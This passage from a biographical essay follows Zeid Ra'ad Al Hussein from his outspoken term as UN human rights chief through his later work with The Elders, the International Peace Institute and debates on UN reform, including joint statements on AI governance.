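Before Zeid took office, his predecessor, Navi Pillay, advised him not to favour any country, and Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch told him to "come out swinging". He tried to follow both pieces of advice. In his first months he said that any state run by the extremist group Islamic State would be a "house of blood". He also reminded the United States that it had a legal duty to prosecute everyone responsible for torture by the CIA, including the senior officials who had ordered it.

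Zeid gave his most disputed speech, *Demagogues and populists must be challenged* (2016), in The Hague on 5 September 2016. He addressed it to Geert Wilders, the Dutch anti-immigration politician, who had just published his election manifesto. He also named seven others, including Donald Trump, then running for president, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and Britain's Nigel Farage. He said they frightened already anxious people further with half-truths, blamed a minority and then offered a return to a pure past that had never existed. He thought Islamic State's propaganda worked in much the same way, though he said he did not equate the politicians' actions with its atrocities.

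That autumn he told reporters that Trump would be dangerous internationally if he governed as he had campaigned. He said he did not want to interfere in an election, but felt bound to speak when the result might lead to more torture or the loss of vulnerable people's rights.

A year later he turned to Myanmar, whose army had begun a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In his speech to the Human Rights Council on 11 September 2017, *UN rights chief emphasizes effects of government inaction regarding human rights issues*, he said more than 270,000 people had fled to Bangladesh in under three weeks. His office had satellite images and reports of soldiers and militiamen burning villages and shooting fleeing civilians. Myanmar had refused to admit investigators, so he could not fully assess the situation, but he said it seemed "a textbook example of ethnic cleansing". He later spoke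 of "elements of genocide" and told Foulkes that Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's elected leader, should have resigned.

In the same speech he said that the war in Syria had "redefined the meaning of the word horror". His office had documented hundreds of air and ground strikes there in 2017, which had killed thousands of civilians, at least a quarter of them children. He blamed all sides, including the forces bombing Islamic State, and again asked the Security Council to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. In March 2018 Russia forced a procedural vote that stopped him from briefing the Council on Syria.

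Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim and each partly control, was harder to investigate because neither country would let his office in to examine reports of violence in 2016. That September, he said that states might shut his office out but "they will not shut us up", according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2016). In 2017, he announced that his staff would monitor Kashmir remotely and publish the results.

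The report, published in June 2018, was OHCHR's first on Kashmir. It criticised both governments, particularly India's for its security forces' use of excessive force, and recommended an international inquiry. India dismissed it as false and politically motivated, and the Human Rights Council did not order an inquiry. The report was easier to challenge because it was written from outside Kashmir, but India could have removed that objection by letting the investigators in.

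### The argument over his mandate

Zeid set out his view most fully when he left office, in UN News' *‘Defend the people, not the States’, says outgoing UN human rights chief*. "Governments are more than capable of defending themselves," he said, and his job was to defend civil society, the marginalised and the oppressed. He saw his office as part of the human rights movement as well as the UN. He had seen in Bosnia "what catastrophes silence can bring", and preferred to err on the side of speaking out. He doubted that a successor could behave very differently, because the victims would soon make their disappointment known.

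Several governments thought Zeid should not be criticising national leaders. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vitaly Churkin, complained in 2016 that Zeid was "overstepping his limits from time to time" by criticising heads of state and government, and should stick to his file. The Philippines objected to his attacks on President Rodrigo Duterte, who had openly supported shooting drug suspects. Duterte's spokesman, Harry Roque, remarked that Jordan's ruler, unlike the Philippine president, was not elected. This was a jibe at Zeid's background, but it also had a serious point, since Duterte answered to voters and Zeid was an appointed official instructed to be impartial and respect domestic jurisdiction.

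Those instructions cannot have required him to stay silent about killings by the state, or the post would have had little purpose. Thousands of people had died in the Philippines, and Zeid could find no sign that anyone had faced prosecution, so the matter was clearly within his mandate. Russia had a better case over the Hague speech. Wilders and Farage did not run governments, and a UN official who attacks candidates before an election will appear to take sides, whatever his reasons.

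Others shared Zeid's aims but doubted his priorities. An OpenGlobalRights article argued that the UN had badly needed someone to name abusers in 1993, but had many such voices by 2018. The Human Rights Council's independent experts had grown from barely a dozen to almost sixty, and UN inquiries were investigating grave crimes in five countries. But OHCHR had proposed no major reform for over a decade. More than half its staff worked in Geneva and New York, while the UN refugee agency had 87 per cent of its staff in the field. The article suggested that a High Commissioner who spoke less might meet less resistance to fixing these problems. It conceded that many states would oppose a stronger office however polite the High Commissioner was, and that public support from Geneva comforted activists in danger.

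Zeid used quiet diplomacy as well as public criticism. He told Foulkes that he spent most of his time writing, calling and talking to governments, and went public when that failed. He gave UN News the example of a foreign minister who avoided him for almost a year over a planned technical mission. When Zeid sent word that he would speak out the next day, the minister called immediately.

### Access and results

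Zeid's bluntness does not seem to have lost his office much of the access it had. India and Pakistan had kept his office out of Kashmir before he announced the remote report, and Myanmar had shut out investigators before he spoke of ethnic cleansing. The United States, which had never replied to Pillay's requests, agreed to an official visit in early 2015, even though Zeid had just called for prosecutions over CIA torture. North Korea, whose repression he called unparalleled in any country at peace, let in a UN expert on disability in 2017. Still, harsh criticism may have made some governments less willing to relent. India continued to refuse access after the Kashmir report, and a visit to China that he had hoped to arrange never took place.

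It is much harder to show that he changed what governments did. Myanmar's army did not stop, and the killings in Syria and the Philippines continued. OpenGlobalRights praised his speeches but was unsure that they "made much difference". Zeid would not claim success and said that victims and activists should judge.

He had more success with the Human Rights Council over Yemen, where his office had verified at least 5,144 civilian deaths by August 2017. That September he asked the Council for the third time to set up an international inquiry, as 62 Yemeni and international organisations had also done. The Council agreed later that month to appoint a group of experts, but the war continued.

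Private approaches also had mixed results. Foulkes recalled visiting Zeid just after he had telephoned Aung San Suu Kyi. He seemed hopeful that she would stop the violence, but she did not. Kompass had more success with France. The independent panel found that the French government took "strong and immediate action" once it had the notes, while an earlier verbal warning to French officers, without the details, had apparently achieved nothing. French judges closed the case in 2018 without charging anyone, but the investigation was still one of the clearer successes of quiet diplomacy in this period, though Zeid had tried to remove Kompass, who was responsible for it.

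### The second term

On 20 December 2017 Zeid emailed his staff to say that he would not seek another four-year term. He wrote that doing so in the political climate of the time "might involve bending a knee in supplication", toning down criticism and weakening the independence of "my voice — which is your voice". Coptic Solidarity (2017) reproduced the Foreign Policy article that made the email public. Raghavan (2017) reported in *United Nations* that the UN tried to play down the decision two days later.

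DW's *UN human rights chief to leave after one term* (2017) reported that António Guterres, who had succeeded Ban as Secretary-General that January, had spoken in support of Zeid, but that there were doubts about the Security Council's five permanent members. The Times of Israel's *Refusing to ‘bend a knee,’ UN human rights czar says he’ll leave* mentioned reports that Guterres himself had put pressure on Zeid. The permanent members have no veto over the post, but the Secretary-General, who has to propose the candidate, needs their goodwill for much else, including his own reappointment.

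None of Zeid's main predecessors had completed two full terms. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wanted to stay on in 2001 but received only one more year after clashing with the United States. Zeid therefore had good reason to expect trouble getting a second term. He withdrew before anyone refused him one, so nobody can say whether his outspokenness would have lost him the job. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, replaced him in September 2018 and also served one term.

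On 24 July 2026 the General Assembly reappointed her successor, the Austrian lawyer Volker Türk, for four years from October. He will be the first High Commissioner to serve two terms. The United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights* gives the results of the three votes that day.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
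| Postpone the decision (United States) | 27 | 63 | 47 |
| Extend Türk's term only to the end of 2026 (Russia) | 19 | 71 | 52 |
| Reappoint Türk for four years (Guterres) | 144 | 10 | 13 |

The United States called the reappointment "classic UN cronyism" and threatened to reconsider its funding. Russia wanted to leave the choice to the next Secretary-General, since Guterres was due to step down in December. Israel accused Türk's office of political bias. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, replied that the 1993 resolution provided for a four-year term, "not 81 days".

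All three opponents had reason to dislike Türk, who had criticised Russia's war in Ukraine, Israel's conduct in Gaza and deaths in American immigration custody (Brunnstrom, 2026, *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*). China voted for him. CIVICUS Lens' *A divided vote for the UN's human rights chief* reports complaints that he had said too little about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, and suggests that Guterres had moved fast to stop opposition from building.

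Türk's success shows that a High Commissioner can offend Washington and Moscow and still win a large majority. Zeid might have done so too, but Guterres would first have had to propose him. In 2017 Guterres was in his first year, and the permanent members could still deny him a second term. By 2026 he was leaving office, and he had worked closely with Türk. Zeid's email was in any case about what he might have to do to keep the job, and the vote for Türk cannot show what Guterres or the major powers would have asked of Zeid.

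## University, think tank and The Elders since 2018

Zeid did not return to Jordan's diplomatic service when he left Geneva in August 2018. The National's *Former UN rights chief Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein to continue his battle* mentioned reports that his criticism of other governments, including allies of Jordan, had caused friction with the country's leaders. He has since worked mostly for a university, a think tank and charities.

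At the University of Pennsylvania, Zeid holds a Perry World House professorship in the practice of law and human rights. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences already listed him at the university when it elected him an honorary member in 2019. Perry World House is the university's centre for international affairs, and American universities give "practice" professorships to people with long professional experience in a field.

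In May 2022 he became chair of the trustees of Shift (Human Rights Defenders, *SHIFT’s new Chair is former High Commissioner Zeid Ra’ad Al Hussein*, 2022). Shift advises on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid harming people and put right any harm they cause.

He also advises Jim Skea, who has chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) since July 2023. The IPCC assesses climate research for governments, whose delegates must approve the summary of each report line by line, so Skea has to manage a negotiation as well as a scientific review. The International Institute for Environment and Development, a London research group, lists Zeid as a senior associate with expertise in "multilateral diplomacy". More recently, the Swedish government appointed him to the governing board of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

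In 2026 he still held the Pennsylvania professorship, belonged to The Elders and led the International Peace Institute (IPI), according to a biography for the SNF Nostos conference. He appears to have kept the IPCC role too.

### The Elders

Zeid joined The Elders in January 2019 with Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia who now chairs the group. Mary Robinson, then the chair and one of Zeid's predecessors as UN human rights chief, welcomed all three, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Prince Zeid Ra’ad Al Hussein joins The Elders*. Ban Ki-moon, who had defeated Zeid in the 2006 contest for Secretary-General and later nominated him as High Commissioner, was also a member.

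The Elders have no formal powers. Members no longer hold public office, so they do not speak for any government, but most are well known enough to get a meeting with a president. They travel in small groups, talk privately to leaders, meet people affected by a conflict and often publish their views. In July 2026, for example, Robinson, Graça Machel, Helen Clark and Hina Jilani spent six days in the West Bank, Israel, Jordan and Lebanon before issuing *Palestine must not disappear* (2026). Members also campaign in public, as Robinson did in a speech defending the International Criminal Court.

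Zeid's first trip with The Elders was to Ethiopia in April 2019, where the delegation met Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed, President Sahle-Work Zewde and other senior officials. He also visited a refugee camp in Gambela, a region that borders South Sudan and shelters hundreds of thousands of people who fled the war there.

The visit came the year after Abiy made peace with Eritrea. He won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, but in November 2020 his government went to war with the rulers of Tigray, Ethiopia's northern region. Nobody could expect a short visit to prevent the war, but the episode shows how hard it is to judge The Elders' private work, since outsiders rarely know what members asked for or whether a leader listened.

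### Joint statements on AI

Zeid has put his name to three joint texts that deal with artificial intelligence. In 2023 The Elders called for a treaty to create an international AI safety agency, inspired by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wanted a government to ask the UN's International Law Commission, through the General Assembly, to draft the treaty. They argued that AI could bring great benefits but threatened humanity's existence without global regulation, and that the industry could not regulate itself. In 2024 The Elders and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a broader open letter. It urged leaders to finance clean energy, restart nuclear arms control talks, conclude a pandemic treaty and begin building global governance of AI. After a UN summit that September,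 The Elders pressed governments to carry out the new Global Digital Compact, including its plans for an international scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the group's current programme, focuses more on warfare. The group wants governments to apply international law to military AI, including commercial systems that armies adopt, and to reach a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. It also wants them to work towards "a global norm-setting body", which sounds less ambitious than the agency it proposed in 2023. Zeid formerly sat on the advisory board of an AI and equality initiative at the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute. He does not appear to have published a statement on AI in his own name, so his views on these proposals are unknown beyond his willingness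 to endorse them.

### The International Peace Institute after Epstein

The International Peace Institute (IPI) was in trouble when Zeid became its president in March 2021. Ruth Forbes Young and Indar Jit Rikhye, an Indian general, had founded it in 1970 in partnership with the UN Secretary-General, U Thant. It publishes research on peace and security and brings diplomats together at its offices across the road from UN headquarters. The Norwegian diplomat Terje Rød-Larsen, who helped broker the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians, had been its president since the mid-2000s.

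Rød-Larsen had accepted donations for IPI from foundations linked to Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for trafficking girls. He had also borrowed money from Epstein in 2013. He resigned on 29 October 2020 and apologised to the board. The board said in the International Peace Institute's *Resignation of President Terje Rød-Larsen* (2020) that it had not known about the donations or the loan. It had certainly learned of the donations by November 2019, when IPI promised to give an equal sum to programmes for victims of trafficking and sexual assault, but Rød-Larsen stayed for almost another year.

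The scandal also threatened IPI's ties with the UN. Secretaries-General had traditionally served as IPI's honorary chair, but António Guterres gave up the position shortly before Rød-Larsen left, according to Dagens Næringsliv's *UN Secretary-General has resigned from the board of Epstein-affiliated think tank* (2020). Guterres did not answer the Norwegian newspaper's questions about Epstein.

The board hired the accounting firm KPMG, which searched more than 152,000 transactions for payments involving Epstein or 56 entities connected with him. The International Peace Institute's *Release of KPMG Forensic Review and IPI Probity Review* (2020) lists five donations between 2011 and 2019 totalling $650,000, about 0.9 per cent of IPI's income over those years. An Epstein entity also reimbursed IPI $14,158 for the economist Lawrence Summers's air fare. KPMG found no other donations and no payments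 from IPI to Epstein.

A second review, by the lawyer Cliff Perlman, found that nobody had broken the law and that Epstein had gained no personal benefit from IPI. It was less independent than KPMG's because Perlman was the board's treasurer. He concluded that Rød-Larsen should have told the board about the donations and should not have taken the loan, but had not technically breached any policy then in force. IPI had already begun vetting donors' character in December 2019, and it later tightened its rules on conflicts of interest, fraud and whistleblowers.

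Adam Lupel, the vice-president, ran the institute for the four months before Zeid arrived. The New School's *NSSR Alumnus Adam Lupel Named Acting President, CEO* shows that Lupel had worked at IPI since 2006, so the staff already had an experienced manager. Zeid brought a reputation for independence and close knowledge of the UN. He had also written the UN's 2005 report on sexual abuse by peacekeepers, which gave him some authority on the subject that had damaged IPI.

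Under Zeid, IPI has continued to focus on how states cooperate and why they fail to. In 2022 it launched the Multilateralism Index with the Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank. The index tracks how much states take part in international cooperation, and how well it works, in fields such as security, trade and public health. Zeid's influence on such work is difficult to separate from that of the researchers who produce it.

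### What causes wars

In these years Zeid has returned to problems he first met in Bosnia. The Elders quote him as saying that wars start because of structural discrimination, "a deliberate attempt to marginalise people", and not because people are poor or illiterate. If he is right, a government that shuts one group out of power risks war even while it builds schools and reduces poverty. He had made a similar case about Kosovo before the International Court of Justice in 2009.

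The main evidence against his view comes from statistical research on civil wars. The American political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin compared countries between 1945 and 1999 and found that poor ones were much more likely to have a civil war. Their measures of discrimination against minority languages and religions did not help predict where wars broke out. They suggested that even a small band of rebels can survive in poor states because their armies and police are weak, whereas grievances are common everywhere.

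Later work gave Zeid's view more support. In 2010 Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min studied individual ethnic groups rather than whole countries, and found that groups excluded from government were considerably more likely to rebel. National averages can hide this because an excluded group may live in a country that treats its other minorities well. The evidence suggests that Zeid is right about discrimination but too quick to dismiss poverty. His explanation also fits civil wars better than wars between states, which often begin over territory, security or a leader's ambitions.

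### How the UN should change

As he left office in 2018, Zeid warned that the UN was close to collapse and blamed the dominance of the Security Council's five permanent members. Freedman and Gordon (2018), in *UN Does Excellent Work But its Security Council Needs Reform*, agreed about the Council but defended the rest of the organisation. Their defence was reasonable, because UN agencies feed refugees and vaccinate children even when the Council is divided over a war.

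By 2025, however, the rest of the UN was in difficulty too. It had run short of money, and Guterres had begun a programme of cuts and mergers called UN80. Zeid attended the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders that September and described it as one of the most fraught in recent memory. He wrote in The Elders' newsletter the following month that the multilateral system stood "at a precipice". His article, *The UN must take the need for reform seriously*, credited the UN with great gains, including disputes it had settled peacefully, but called for honest reflection and bold reform to restore its legitimacy.

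A commentary carried by United Nations University argued that the UN's leaders should instead spend their political capital in 2026 on getting the Security Council's five permanent members to work constructively within the UN as it stands. It said the UN had spent too much of 2025 looking inward while it failed to respond to the wars in Sudan, Ukraine and Gaza.

There is a strong practical reason for this. Two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify any change to the UN Charter, so each permanent member can block a plan to weaken its own veto. But persuasion depends on the same five governments, and some of them are fighting in the wars the Council is supposed to end, or arming one side. Zeid's alternative at least includes changes that other states could make without them, such as improving how the UN spends its money.

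In about May 2026, Zeid wrote about the choice of Guterres's successor in *The choice of the next Secretary-General could decide the UN’s fate*. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for more than two months, peace talks had stalled and ships could not pass through the Strait of Hormuz. He wrote that the scope for political leadership was shrinking, even though people might expect a Secretary-General to play a critical part in resolving such a conflict. The Secretary-General commands no army and has no vote in the Security Council. The office depends on its holder's skill as a mediator and willingness to speak out, including by using the Charter right to bring any threat to peace to the Council's attention.

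In *Next U.N. Secretary-General Must Be More Than Mediator-in-Chief*, Street and Kisumbi (2026) warned against relying too heavily on crisis mediation. They argued that it would succeed only if the next Secretary-General also made peacebuilding, the slower work of dealing with the causes of violence, a priority. They were not replying to Zeid, but his account of what causes wars supports their argument, because ending discrimination takes much longer than the weeks in which a mediator can arrange a ceasefire.

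### What leaders owe to international law

In the same newsletter, Zeid called the attacks on Iran "illegal". He has described human rights law as the product of generations of suffering and said people must guard it "passionately". He thinks leaders should obey international law even when it is inconvenient. In a May 2022 article for Project Syndicate, he, Kofi Annan's widow, Nane, and others argued that the crises of the time called for leaders with Annan's virtues.

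The United States and Israel say their strikes on Iran were self-defence. The UN Charter allows a state to use force without the Security Council's permission only "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments read this to include an attack that is about to happen, and argue that no state should have to wait for a nuclear-armed enemy to strike first. Most international lawyers reject force against a more distant danger, because almost any state could claim such a danger to justify attacking a rival. Zeid's position is closer to the Charter's wording, though it leaves a threatened state dependent on a Council that may do nothing.

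His two demands of a Secretary-General can also conflict. In 2004 Annan called the invasion of Iraq illegal, and his relations with Washington suffered. A successor who said the same about Iran might find it harder to mediate between the two sides, but staying silent would risk repeating the caution that Zeid had criticised in UN officials in Bosnia.
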